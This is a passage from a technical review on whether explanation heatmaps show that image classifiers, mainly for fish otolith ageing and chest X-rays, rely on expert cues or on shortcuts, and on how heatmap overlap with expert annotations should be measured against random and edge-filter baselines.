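Godiksen and colleagues include a one-paragraph summary of a herring study that Krzysztof Świtek presented at their October 2025 workshop. The researchers trained ResNet-34, a 34-layer convolutional network, to classify otolith photographs as coming from the northern or southern component of the central Baltic herring stock, and then applied Grad-CAM. According to the summary, the network focused mainly on "biologically relevant otolith features", such as the edge and certain structures.

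Although the otolith's outline is a proxy cue for age, relevance at the edge may well reflect an expert cue in this task, because scientists have used outlines to distinguish fish populations since the 1980s. The summary does not specify which features experts use to separate these two groups of herring, so readers cannot compare those features with the areas Grad-CAM highlighted.

The summary contains no heatmaps and describes the accuracy only as "relatively high". It also doesn't report how much relevance fell on the edge, or any test in which the researchers altered the edge. A figure for the edge is important because Grad-CAM has low resolution. On a 7 × 7 map, for example, the outline of a round otolith six cells wide would pass through 24 of the 45 cells that contain any part of the otolith. Even randomly placed hot spots would therefore often seem to highlight the edge.

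The northern herring also grew more slowly than the southern herring and included a larger share of older fish. If 70% of the northern fish and 30% of the southern fish were over a certain age, a network that only separated old from young could classify 70% of a balanced sample correctly. Its heatmaps might also highlight the edge. Testing the study's network on northern and southern fish of the same age would show how much it relied on the age difference.

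### The evidence for the ICES judgement

The workshop judged that most networks trained only on images and ages rely on size instead of the growth zones, and Godiksen and colleagues cite five studies as examples. Two are the Greenland halibut studies by Moen and colleagues and by Martinsen and colleagues. The other three are *Age interpretation of cod otoliths using deep learning* by Moen, Vabø and colleagues (2023), a study of red mullet by Politikos and colleagues, and *Automatic interpretation of salmon scales using deep learning* (2021). The list does not include Ordoñez and colleagues, although they examined heatmaps in more detail than Martinsen and colleagues did.

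Both halibut studies found that the networks underestimated the ages of old fish. Hutniczak notes that the variance of the predictions increased with age in the study by Moen and colleagues, whereas Martinsen and colleagues found roughly the same spread of errors at every age. A constant spread is consistent with the workshop's explanation that old otoliths change little from one year to the next. If a network therefore gave all old fish the same age, its predictions would be too low for the oldest fish but would not be scattered at any one age. But a shortage of old fish in the training data could produce the same pattern, so neither result shows that the network relied on size.

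The two studies also differ in their evidence that the model uses size. Moen and colleagues found that predicted age closely followed the otolith's area. Martinsen and colleagues scaled every otolith to the same height, and their heatmaps highlighted the nucleus and possibly the fingers. Both features change as the otolith grows, but neither is a direct measure of its size.

The red mullet study is a poor test of the judgement. Hutniczak reports that the predicted age was correct for 69.2% of the fish and one year off for another 28.2%, but the oldest class was "5 and older", so we can learn little from these results about how a network handles old fish. Martinsen and colleagues mention that the network learned to predict the fish's length at the same time as its age. Training therefore directly rewarded it for finding features related to size, unlike training on age alone.

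The salmon study used scales, not otoliths. Readers of salmon scales estimate two ages, the years a fish spent in the river and the years it spent at sea. In a collection of 9,056 images, the network predicted sea age correctly for 87% of fish and river age for 63%. The researchers also compared the network with six experts on another 150 scales, where it had the second-highest agreement on sea age (94%) but the lowest on river age (66%).

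Reliance on size could explain this difference. If salmon do most of their growing at sea, a large scale would suggest many years at sea but give little information about how long the fish had lived in the river. But a network that used the growth rings could have the same difficulty, because the rings from the river are the most closely spaced. The experts also disagreed more about river age, and they had extra information, such as which river a fish came from. Endre Moen, one of the researchers, told the Institute of Marine Research (2022) that the network might use the shape and size of the scales or "completely different things".

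At the workshop, Elli Kiourani presented a network for sole, a flatfish, that also underestimated the ages of older fish. The researchers had cut and stained the otoliths before photographing them, so a lack of preparation does not explain the error. But they had only 184 images, which could have been too few for the network to learn to use the zones, even if the zones were clearly visible.

The cited studies therefore support the workshop's view that these networks do worse on old fish. They give much less support to the claim that the networks use size, and that support comes mainly from Greenland halibut.

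### Do recent studies publish heatmaps?

Explanation heatmaps do not seem to be standard in otolith ageing studies. The May 2026 preprint *Otolith Image Based Age Classification of Japanese Jack Mackerel Trachurus japonicus* has a figure called a heatmap, but it shows how accuracy varied with the training settings. The preprint suggests that future work use explanation heatmaps to check whether the network focused on the otolith or on background artefacts.

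This check would be useful because the researchers padded each photograph to make it square without distorting the otolith's outline. The width of the padding depends on the shape of the original photograph, so if someone had cropped the photographs closely around the otoliths, the padding would show how elongated each otolith was. A network could use that as a cue to age. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that their network had learned to use padding to recognise aeroplanes.

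Work on salmon scales shows a similar pattern. *Identifying escaped farmed salmon from fish scales using deep learning* (Willmes, Aamodt and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained on nearly 90,000 images to distinguish farmed from wild fish. Experts look for evenly spaced rings, which form when a farmed fish grows steadily. In tests on fish whose origin was known without experts' labels, the network misclassified one of 1,890 genetically confirmed wild fish and three of 438 fish taken directly from farms.

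These results are strong evidence that the predictions are accurate, but they do not show that the network used ring spacing. The images came from two archives, one with photographs of scales and the other with photographs of imprints in plastic. If farmed fish were more common in one archive, the network could have used the difference in appearance between scales and imprints as a shortcut. Willmes and colleagues also left heatmap methods to future work.

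Hutniczak instead used five networks with different random starting values to estimate how uncertain each prediction was. Among the 20% of 2024 Pacific halibut images on which the networks agreed most closely, more than 80% of the predictions were within one year of the age a reader had assigned, compared with 60% overall. This helps an agency decide which otoliths to send to a reader. But the agency cannot tell from the agreement which cue the networks use. If all five judged age by size, they could agree closely on a fast-growing young fish and all overestimate its age.

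In the workshop's advice on good practice, Godiksen and colleagues recommend that researchers standardise their images, share data and code where possible, and report model settings and performance measures. They do not mention heatmaps or other tests of which features a network uses, although they see the opacity of these networks as a serious obstacle to using them in fisheries assessment. Several groups at the workshop preferred to train networks to mark the growth zones, an approach that a later section covers.

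There also seems to be no published ageing study that measures relevance on individual annual zones in images sharp enough to show them. The dataset that Martinsen and colleagues used would be a practical starting point, because it is public and its 600 × 600 pixel images have about 5.5 times as many pixels as the versions used for training. If 600 pixels cover the full height of an original photograph, an outer zone 12 pixels wide in that photograph would span almost 4 pixels, compared with about 1.6 in the training versions.

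## What have heatmaps exposed in other biological and medical images?

Researchers have used heatmaps to find shortcuts in models trained on horse photographs, chest X-rays and images of sugar beet leaves, and then confirmed the shortcuts by altering the images. These studies, from 2019 and 2020, are still among the clearest examples because they included that test. No published otolith study seems to have both found a shortcut with a heatmap and confirmed it this way.

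### A source tag on horse photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared the older horse classifier described earlier with a neural network on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 everyday photographs. The two recognised horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse photographs above the rest, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

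The heatmaps differed much more than these scores did. The network's relevance was highest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was highest on the source tag in the bottom left corner. The researchers tested both classifiers by removing and adding the tag, and the results leave little doubt that the older one used it. Removing the tag hardly changed the network's output. The same change removed the relevance in the corner of the older classifier's heatmap but left the rest of the heatmap unchanged.

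Researchers had used this collection for almost a decade without noticing the tags. Yet *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the heatmap of a single test image can be enough to expose such a cue. The tag is easy to recognise as a shortcut because it is small, separate from the animal and has nothing to do with what makes an animal a horse.

The same classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the photograph. It labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane", and the heatmap showed strong evidence against "boat". Water is harder to dismiss than a tag because boats are usually on water, but it becomes a shortcut when the classifier has to recognise a boat somewhere else.

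### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) suspected that these networks had mostly learned to tell image collections apart. The X-rays of infected patients usually came from one source and those of uninfected patients from another, so any systematic difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis.

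They reproduced the approach with a 121-layer convolutional network. The negative X-rays came from a collection of 112,120 images from one American hospital, and the positive ones from 408 images that other researchers had gathered from scientific publications and websites. The network did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. A network trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other collection, even though the Spanish positive and negative X-rays came from the same region.

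The researchers checked some other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models lost just as much. The loss also remained when Spanish X-rays counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in them. But the researchers could not tell from these checks which features had failed to transfer.

The researchers made heatmaps with a variant of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images, in this case X-rays of uninfected patients. Some maps highlighted the lungs, as a radiologist would expect. The maps also frequently highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm, arrows added by hand, and laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body. These markers differed in style between the positive and negative collections.

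DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they show, the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive X-ray and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Because any pasted patch can disturb a network, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the odds for the positive X-ray as much, and only four raised the odds for the negative one more.

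They also tested the shoulders, which the heatmaps often highlighted at the upper edge of positive X-rays. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray into the top corners raised the predicted odds about 700-fold, again a larger increase than nearly all of the random patches produced. The network had apparently learned how staff positioned patients. The researchers give the same explanation for the highlighting at the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, but they tested only the markers and the shoulders.

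Heatmaps show where relevance is high, but not what would have to change there to alter the classification. The researchers therefore trained a generative adversarial network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the density of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but it also added or removed markers and altered the image borders. The original classifiers generally assigned the altered X-rays to the new class, so the changes must have included most of the features they used.

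DeGrave and colleagues conclude that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of the performance. They argue that half of the performance failed to transfer to other hospitals, and that part of the rest could come from shortcuts, because networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections. The exact share is uncertain, since real signs of disease can also look different on other equipment. Shortcuts could transfer with otoliths too, since a network that judges age by size could do well in another year simply because the fish grew at the same rate.

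The shortcuts in X-rays were harder to notice than the tag on horse photographs. In an account of the work by the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021), Joseph Janizek explained that the network might seem to behave well on a few X-rays and that the problems became clear only across many.

### Diseased sugar beet leaves

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) studied Cercospora leaf spot, a fungal disease of sugar beet. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on a nutrient gel (agar), and photographed each disc on five consecutive days. The camera recorded many wavelengths of visible and near-infrared light. Of the 2,410 images, 504 came from healthy plants and 1,906 from plants the researchers had infected.

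A convolutional network reached 99% balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on healthy samples and its accuracy on infected samples. This seemed too high, because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

The researchers made Grad-CAM heatmaps and sorted them with a version of SpRAy. The relevance covered large parts of the leaf in healthy samples but was on the agar in infected samples, even when the leaf had obvious spots. Because of the heatmaps, they measured the light that the agar reflected, which they could do without the network, and found a difference between healthy and infected samples.

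They also replaced everything around the leaf in the test images. When they filled the background with its average colour in the training images, accuracy fell to 81%. When they used the average colour of the whole images, leaf included, it fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Both results support the heatmaps, but the second fall may be larger partly because the network had never seen a background that mixed the colours of leaf and agar. The fall to 81% is therefore the more cautious estimate of how much the network depended on the agar.

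### Cases since 2024

Networks that learn from unlabelled images can also pick up shortcuts, which can then affect any classifier that uses their features. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, reused the two X-ray collections that DeGrave and colleagues had used for their first network. They took features from PubMedCLIP, a network trained on a large collection of medical images, and trained a small classifier on them to detect COVID-19. Its balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every X-ray from the American hospital correctly, but wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the uninfected patients in the other collection.

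Researchers used an extension of LRP that shows which parts of two images make a network treat them as similar. In pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, those parts were written annotations. General-purpose networks had similar problems. Several matched photographs of fish by the people holding them and gave the fish little relevance. When the researchers kept only photographs with people in them and rebalanced the classes, one network's accuracy at classifying fish fell from 83.1% to 75.6%.

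Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a simple program that detects defects in manufactured goods by comparing each image with images of intact ones. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but some relevance fell on the background. They separated coarse from fine patterns and traced the background relevance to very fine detail. When they switched to resizing software that smooths such detail away, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. The new images were arguably better, but they no longer contained a pattern the program depended on. A laboratory that changes how it shrinks otolith photographs could alter a network's age estimates in the same way.

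The 2025 Alzheimer's study by Tinauer and colleagues, described earlier, attributed a shortcut to removing the skull from brain scans, but one of its results complicates that explanation. When the researchers left the skull in and converted the scans to black and white at the highest of three thresholds, accuracy was 78%, compared with 71% for ordinary scans. Sharp edges therefore seem to have helped even without skull removal. The evidence for the shortcut is also weaker than the evidence from the X-ray markers, because the researchers trained a new network on each version of the scans instead of altering the contour in scans given to an already trained network.

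In agricultural image collections, the correct class can often be predicted from the background. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes a model that was given only eight background pixels from each photograph in PlantVillage, a widely used collection of plant disease images. It classified 49% of the photographs correctly, compared with 2.6% expected by chance. Classification from patches that were mostly background was also better than chance in six of eight agricultural collections. These experiments show that a network could use the background as a shortcut, but not that one trained on whole photographs does.

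Heatmaps could help answer that second question, but researchers often only inspect them by eye. *Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection Using EfficientNet-B0* (2026) criticises Grad-CAM checks in this field for not measuring how much the background influences the predictions.

### Heatmaps as confirmation

Researchers also use heatmaps to support the claim that a network relies on real biology. In *Deep learning models link local cellular features with whole-animal growth dynamics*, Yang, Liaw and colleagues (2025) studied zebrafish larvae whose skin cells they had labelled in many colours. Cells descended from the same cell share a colour, so a patch of one colour marks a clone. The researchers took 722 close-up skin images from 361 larvae and trained a vision transformer to predict whether each larva was small, medium or large. It reached an F-score of 0.91,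 compared with 0.76 for a simpler model that used measurements such as the number and average size of the cells.

In small larvae, the Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted isolated patches that corresponded to single cells. In large larvae, they highlighted broader areas that overlapped with clones, and the largest hot spots were about 17% larger. Yang and colleagues concluded that the network probably relied on the growth of clones.

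This is plausible, since earlier work had shown that cells divide more in larger larvae. But the heatmaps add only modest evidence, because a randomly placed hot spot will overlap a clone more often when clones cover more of the skin. A comparison with random hot spots, like the random patches in the X-ray study, would show whether the overlap was greater than chance would produce. The researchers also left out the medium-sized larvae, which were the hardest for the network to classify.

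They got better evidence in a second experiment by training the network on images without certain features. One version removed the cells' texture, another also removed the clones, and a third left only the area the cells covered. The F-score fell as features were removed, so the network had not learned only from clones. As with the otolith silhouettes, the experiment shows which features are useful for the task, but only indirectly which ones the original network used.

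In the same paper, heatmaps gave reason to doubt a network that Yang and colleagues trained on ordinary photographs of whole larvae. They had resized the photographs to the same dimensions to remove information about size. The network still reached an F-score of 0.71 overall and did especially well on small larvae, but its heatmaps for small larvae highlighted the blank space around the body. Resizing probably left information about the larva's size or proportions in that space. The researchers could have tested this by changing the amount of blank space, but the paper describes no such test.

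A study of dogs shows how the choice of images can bias this kind of check. In *A Comparative Analysis of Deep Convolutional Networks for Automated Diagnosis*, Okur, Baykal and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to detect retinal detachment in 2,000 photographs of the back of the eye from 275 dogs at three clinics. The best network was 89% accurate. The researchers made Grad-CAM heatmaps only for correctly classified images, and used them to confirm that the networks focused on clinically relevant parts of the retina and not on artefacts.

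The images that a network gets wrong are often the most informative. A network that follows an artefact is still right unless the artefact and the disease point to different answers. Suppose a network classifies 360 of 400 images correctly, and an artefact determines 50 of its predictions, of which 30 are wrong. Only 20 of the 360 heatmaps for correct predictions (6%) would then highlight the artefact, compared with 30 of the 40 heatmaps for errors (75%). Someone who looked at a few correct examples would probably miss the artefact.

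Okur and colleagues could easily have shown heatmaps for all the errors made by the best network in the dog study. The paper reports a validation set of 400 images, but the reported accuracy, precision and recall fit a set of 55 cases, a fifth of the 275 dogs. If the set had 55 cases, the best network missed three detachments and raised three false alarms, so showing every error would have taken six heatmaps.

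*3BTRON* (Fletcher-Lloyd, Bravo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) includes a fuller selection of Grad-CAM heatmaps, covering correct predictions, images on which the network was uncertain, and high-confidence errors. The network distinguishes old from young mice in electron microscope images of the blood-brain barrier. Showing all three kinds of heatmap was particularly useful because the network correctly classified only 69% of the images from old mice and 53% of those from young mice before the researchers set the uncertain ones aside. Even a network that guesses will get some images right, and the heatmap for a lucky guess can highlight a reasonable structure.

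### Why exposing a shortcut is easier than confirming an expert cue

If a heatmap highlights a tag, a marker or the agar, researchers can test whether the network relies on it by removing it and seeing whether the prediction changes. A heatmap that highlights the right organ doesn't show which feature of the organ the network uses, because size, shape, texture and brightness all occupy the same pixels.

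Bayes' rule makes the difference clear. Let A and B be two cues that the network might use:

odds of A against B after the heatmap = odds before × P(heatmap | A) / P(heatmap | B)

Suppose a classifier that uses the tag in the horse photographs produces a hot spot in the corner 80% of the time, and one that uses the horse does so 2% of the time. Seeing the hot spot then multiplies the odds that the classifier uses the tag rather than the horse by 40. Now suppose a network that uses the outline of an otolith and one that uses the crowded annual zones both produce a hot spot at the edge 80% of the time. Seeing that hot spot leaves the odds between the two explanations unchanged, however many fish show the same pattern.

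The problem is worse for cues that affect the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays with networks designed to detect particular kinds of shortcut. In COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative X-rays. The other three collections, which medical professionals assembled, did not have these shortcuts. A network that relied on sharpness could produce a heatmap centred on the lungs, where a radiologist would expect to see relevance, because the lungs contain many fine edges.

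People may be unable to see such a cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists visible shortcuts in medical images, such as surgical ink on skin and chest drains in X-rays, but also mentions that networks can predict a patient's race from several types of medical image in which experts see no sign of it. *Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) notes that networks respond to invisible traces of how an image was acquired. A heatmap can at best show where such a trace is, and an expert who looks there may see only healthy tissue.

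A hot spot in a suspicious place doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut either, because the heatmap can be wrong. Researchers can test heatmap methods by planting shortcuts, as a later section explains. A false alarm about a tag wastes one experiment, whereas wrongly concluding that the model uses the right features can lead researchers to stop looking for shortcuts.

### Could an unexpected region be real biology?

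A hot spot in an unexpected place could also mark a biological sign that experts have overlooked, but well-documented examples of this are much harder to find than examples of shortcuts. In the zebrafish study, the researchers already knew that clones grow with the animal, so the heatmaps supported a known relationship.

In the sugar beet study, Schramowski and colleagues retrained their network to ignore the agar, and the new heatmaps highlighted the leaf, often at the disease spots. The retrained network still had a balanced accuracy of 95%, and it could recognise infected leaves without visible symptoms. If it had relied only on visible spots, it would have recognised the healthy samples and about half of the infected ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 75%, so it must have used something else. The researchers found that it relied mainly on wavelengths outside the three colour bands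 of an ordinary photograph.

The fungus may change how a leaf reflects infrared light before spots appear, which would be a real sign of disease that people cannot see. But the researchers had infected the plants by spraying them with fungal spores and keeping them in plastic bags in very humid air for 48 hours, while the healthy leaves came from untreated plants. The spraying or the humidity could also have changed the leaves. Testing the network on plants sprayed without spores and bagged in the same way would show whether it had detected the disease or the treatment.

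Ordoñez and colleagues found high relevance at the rear edge of the halibut otolith in older fish, although the otolith hardly grows there. This raises a similar question of whether the edge contains a sign of age that readers have missed. Showing that it does would require measuring a feature there that changes with age in fish of known age, and then showing that altering this feature changes the network's estimate.

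## How can agreement between a heatmap and expert annotation be measured?

A biologist can compare a heatmap with an expert mask, a region of the image that an expert has marked as containing the relevant structure. The comparison gives every image a score, so it can cover far more fish than anyone could inspect by eye. But a score means little until the biologist compares it with the score of a map unrelated to the network.

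### How experts make masks

Otolith readers already mark each annual zone with a dot along the counting axis. To turn the dots into a mask, someone has to widen each dot into a short strip or trace the zone around the nucleus. The chosen strip width affects every score described below.

Radiologists usually outline a lesion or draw a box around it. A box is quicker but would not work for an annual zone, because it would also contain everything inside the ring. Some collections are annotated more carefully than others. For VinDr-CXR, a set of chest X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, three radiologists marked each training image independently and five reached a consensus on each test image, according to *Beyond the First Read* (2025). In ChestX-ray14, the American collection that DeGrave and colleagues used, a single radiologist drew each box after seeing the name of the finding, as Qiu (2026)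 notes in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*.

Eye tracking records where experts look without asking them to draw anything. Software turns the fixations into a map by blurring each one into a patch, usually giving longer fixations more weight. The map includes places the expert checked and dismissed, and people tend to look at the centre of an image whatever they are searching for. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) corrected for this centre bias on 91 chest X-rays. After the correction, the correlation between one radiologist's gaze and the average of the others was only 0.028.

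Experts also disagree about outlines. Saporta, Gui and colleagues asked two radiologists to outline findings on chest X-rays and three others to outline the same findings separately (*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, 2022). Qiu later found that the second group's outlines typically had 68% of the area of the first group's. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), two radiologists re-examined 120 boxes that other radiologists had marked. One judged that only 48% of the boxes covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that only 39% did. A heatmap could therefore highlight the right place and still score low against an expert's annotation.

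Otolith readers often disagree about how many zones an otolith has. Scoring a second reader's marks against the first reader's shows how high a heatmap could reasonably score.

### What the common measures reward

In the formulas below, M is the set of pixels in the mask, |M| is the number of those pixels, and Rᵢ is the relevance of pixel i, with negative scores set to zero.

The pointing game uses only the pixel with the highest relevance. The map scores a hit if that pixel is in the mask:

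hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

A randomly chosen pixel is more likely to fall inside a large mask than a small one, so large masks inflate the hit rate. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, also point out that always choosing the centre of the image works well on ordinary photographs.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares areas. The researcher sets a threshold, and the pixels with relevance above it form a region B:

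IoU = |B ∩ M| / |B ∪ M|

A heatmap gets a high IoU only if it covers the whole mask and little else. Arras and colleagues criticize this requirement because a network may need only part of an object. For example, if a network counted only the wide inner zones, even a perfectly accurate heatmap would have a low IoU against a mask of all the zones.

They proposed two measures that avoid this requirement. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of relevance inside the mask:

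share = Σ Rᵢ over M / Σ Rᵢ over all pixels

Relevance rank accuracy takes the |M| pixels with the highest relevance, called T here, and measures how many of them are in the mask:

rank accuracy = |T ∩ M| / |M|

Rank accuracy needs no threshold, and a few extreme pixels cannot dominate it, but it does not reflect how much pixels differ in relevance.

The share of relevance inside the mask depends on the mask's size. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) therefore divides this share by the fraction of the area that the mask covers. The paper calls the ratio enrichment, and a map with uniform relevance has an enrichment of 1.

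Suppose an otolith covers 1,000 pixels and the marked zones cover 200 of them. Suppose the zones hold 30% of the relevance and contain 70 of the 200 highest-scoring pixels, including the highest-scoring one.

| Measure | This heatmap | Random map, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Hit | Hit in 20% of fish |
| IoU, using the top 200 pixels | 0.21 | About 0.11 |
| Share of relevance | 30% | 20% |
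| Enrichment | 1.5 | 1 |
| Rank accuracy | 35% | 20% |

The same heatmap looks perfect by one measure and poor by another, so a score needs its random value beside it.

The threshold alone can greatly change the IoU. *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging* (2025) keeps the top 5% of pixels, while *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination* (2021) keeps the top 30%. In the otolith example, the top 5% is 50 pixels, so even a perfect map could not exceed an IoU of 50/200, or 0.25. With the top 30%, the limit would be 200/300, or 0.67.

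Qiu measured this effect on 984 boxes from ChestX-ray14, using class activation mapping, a forerunner of Grad-CAM. Raising the threshold on the same heatmaps from 50% to 70% of each map's range increased the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.1 from 53% to 59%. But it halved the share with an IoU of at least 0.5, from 14% to 7%.

A small error in position lowers IoU more for thin structures than for wide ones. If a strip is 3 pixels wide and the heatmap highlights an identical strip one pixel to the side, the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. The same error on a lesion 30 pixels wide gives 29/31, or 0.94. In the earlier example of an old fish, ten outer zones shared 14 pixels of the shrunken image, so an error of one pixel could move the relevance from a light band to a dark one. Grad-CAM's coarse grid would spread relevance over both zones and gaps, giving an enrichment near 1 even for a network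 that relied entirely on the zones.

Widening the strips allows for such errors but weakens the test. If the strips cover 60% of the otolith, enrichment cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

The enrichment score also depends on the area used for comparison. If the otolith fills 40% of the photograph, strips that cover 20% of the otolith cover only 8% of the photograph. A map with uniform relevance on the otolith and none on the background would put 20% of its relevance in the strips, an enrichment of 2.5, only because the network ignored the background. A test for zones should therefore use only the pixels inside the otolith and report the background's share of relevance separately.

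### Which controls does an overlap score need?

An enrichment of 1.5 can arise even if the network does not favour the zones, because zones are alternating light and dark bands, and a plain edge filter highlights such bands in any photograph. The Sobel filter, for example, calculates how sharply brightness changes at each pixel and uses nothing from the network. If it puts 32% of its total on the marked zones, its enrichment is 1.6. The network's 1.5 is then no evidence either way about whether it uses the zones, because a heatmap that only traced edges would have scored at least as well.

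Edge filters can be strong baselines. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) compared them with 16 heatmap methods on artificial images with known correct answers. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) used the same benchmark. In one of its tests with sharp-edged shapes, the filters matched or beat every heatmap method, including the paper's own. They failed on artificial brain lesions without clear edges. Annual zones in a sharp photograph are more like the sharp-edged shapes.

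Overlap can also result from the mask's position. A researcher can test this by moving the strips outward by half a zone, which keeps their area the same but places them between the reader's marks. If the shifted strips hold 29% of the relevance, the marked bands hardly differ from their surroundings in the map. Repeating this with many small shifts and rotations gives a range of scores that the real mask should exceed.

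Qiu applied the same idea to chest X-rays by moving the box obtained from each heatmap without changing its size. For an enlarged heart, a box in a fixed position met the loosest overlap criterion every time. Class activation mapping clearly beat the moved boxes on two of the seven other findings, and Grad-CAM did so on three or four, depending on the overlap measure. The test can be passed, since radiologists' outlines on another collection beat their own moved boxes on four to seven of seven or eight findings.

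A network's design can create overlap before training, because even random filters respond to edges. The researcher can check this by computing heatmaps for an untrained network of the same design. If that network also puts about 30% of its relevance on the zones, training on fish ages cannot explain the overlap.

Comparing heatmaps for correct and wrong predictions tests whether overlap helps tell them apart. Chapagai and colleagues trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on ChestX-ray14, then tested them on X-rays from the same hospital as the training images, from Stanford and from Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms. For the convolutional network, the median enrichment of the chest region was 1.55 to 1.67 for both correct findings and false alarms.

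At the original hospital, a correct finding had higher enrichment than a false alarm 48% of the time, which is no better than chance. In Hanoi the figure was 62%, compared with 69% for the network's own confidence. Adding enrichment to a confidence-based error detector never raised its figure by more than about one percentage point. The maps changed almost completely when the researchers randomised the last layer, so they did depend on training.

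Their mask covered the whole chest, so a mask of only the lesion might have been more informative. With otoliths, a network can use the zones and still miscount them. If overlap were equal for right and wrong ages, the network might still be using the zones, but a biologist could not use overlap to decide which ages to trust.

It would be more convincing if the network put 50% of its relevance on the zones while the edge filter, the shifted strips and the untrained network all gave about 30%. A harder test is to compare relevance on annual zones with relevance on checks, which are bands that do not mark years. An edge filter highlights both equally if they have the same contrast, but a network that had learned to count years should treat them differently.

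### Edge strength and human attention

The eye-tracking study *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) shows how well simple baselines can do. The researchers recorded the gaze of 49 people looking at 200 photographs. One group described each scene, and the other described what a person in the photograph was paying attention to. The researchers also trained four captioning models on the same tasks and compared the models' attention maps with the gaze maps. Attention maps show which parts of the image a model weights as it writes each word, so they differ from relevance maps, but comparing them with gaze maps poses the same problem.

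The correlation between two people averaged only 0.27 on the attention task and 0.25 on the description task. Christian and colleagues used these values as the human ceiling and expressed the other scores as percentages of them.

| Map compared with human gaze | Attention task | Description task |
|---|---|---|
| Best trained model | 89% | 89% |
| Weakest trained model | 57% | 48% |
| Sobel edge strength | 67% | 80% |
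| Average gaze on the other photographs | 74% | 94% |

On the description task, edge strength scored higher than two of the four trained models, and the average gaze map, which doesn't use the photograph, scored higher than all four. Without these baselines, a reader might have concluded from the best model's 89% that it attended to scenes much as people do.

The researchers then removed the part of each correlation that the average gaze map could explain. The best model's score on the description task fell from 89% to 54%, while edge strength scored 66%, higher than every trained model. This comparison somewhat favours edge strength, because the researchers blurred the edge maps by the amount that worked best but did not blur the models' maps. All four models still predicted gaze better than chance after the correction, so the average gaze map did not explain all of their agreement with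 people.

The study also shows a weakness of rank-based scores, which ignore how large the differences in importance are. The two models that matched human gaze best ranked the patches in roughly the right order, but they spread their attention almost evenly over 195 of the 196 patches, whereas people concentrated on the equivalent of about 18 to 26.

For otoliths, a researcher could similarly control for edge strength and distance from the nucleus, then test whether the heatmap still predicts the reader's marks.

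### What chest X-ray benchmarks have found

Saporta and colleagues were the first to compare heatmaps for several chest findings with a human benchmark. They tested seven methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, LRP and occlusion, on 668 X-rays from 500 patients, and scored the heatmaps for ten of the 14 labels that the networks predicted. Grad-CAM on a 121-layer convolutional network generally did best, but its average IoU was 24% lower than that of the comparison radiologists, and its hit rate was 29% lower.

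The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is the most relevant to annual zones. The network detected these devices almost perfectly, but the peak of the heatmap fell on them in only 36% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists. Overlap was generally worse for small or elongated findings. A heatmap can therefore score poorly on thin structures even when the network detects them very well. The researchers could not tell whether the network had used other evidence or the heatmap had marked the wrong place, a problem discussed in the next section.

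Some results depended on the measure. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists', but its hit rate was not significantly better. This may be partly because the comparison radiologists drew smaller outlines, which limits IoU even when the outlines are in the right place.

Newer work still finds a gap between heatmaps and radiologists. On 520 findings from the same collection, Chapagai and colleagues measured Grad-CAM hit rates of 58% for the convolutional network and 38% for the transformer, compared with 89% for radiologists. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention heatmaps directly instead of drawing masks. They rated 54% of the heatmaps acceptable, while 27% missed the disease altogether, mostly because they highlighted pacemaker leads and other devices.

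Low overlap between a heatmap and an expert's annotation can be the most useful result, because it can reveal that the model relies on a shortcut. When the network in *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) wrongly diagnosed a collapsed lung, all four heatmap methods highlighted the chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. A low overlap score would have correctly indicated that the network was relying on the tube.

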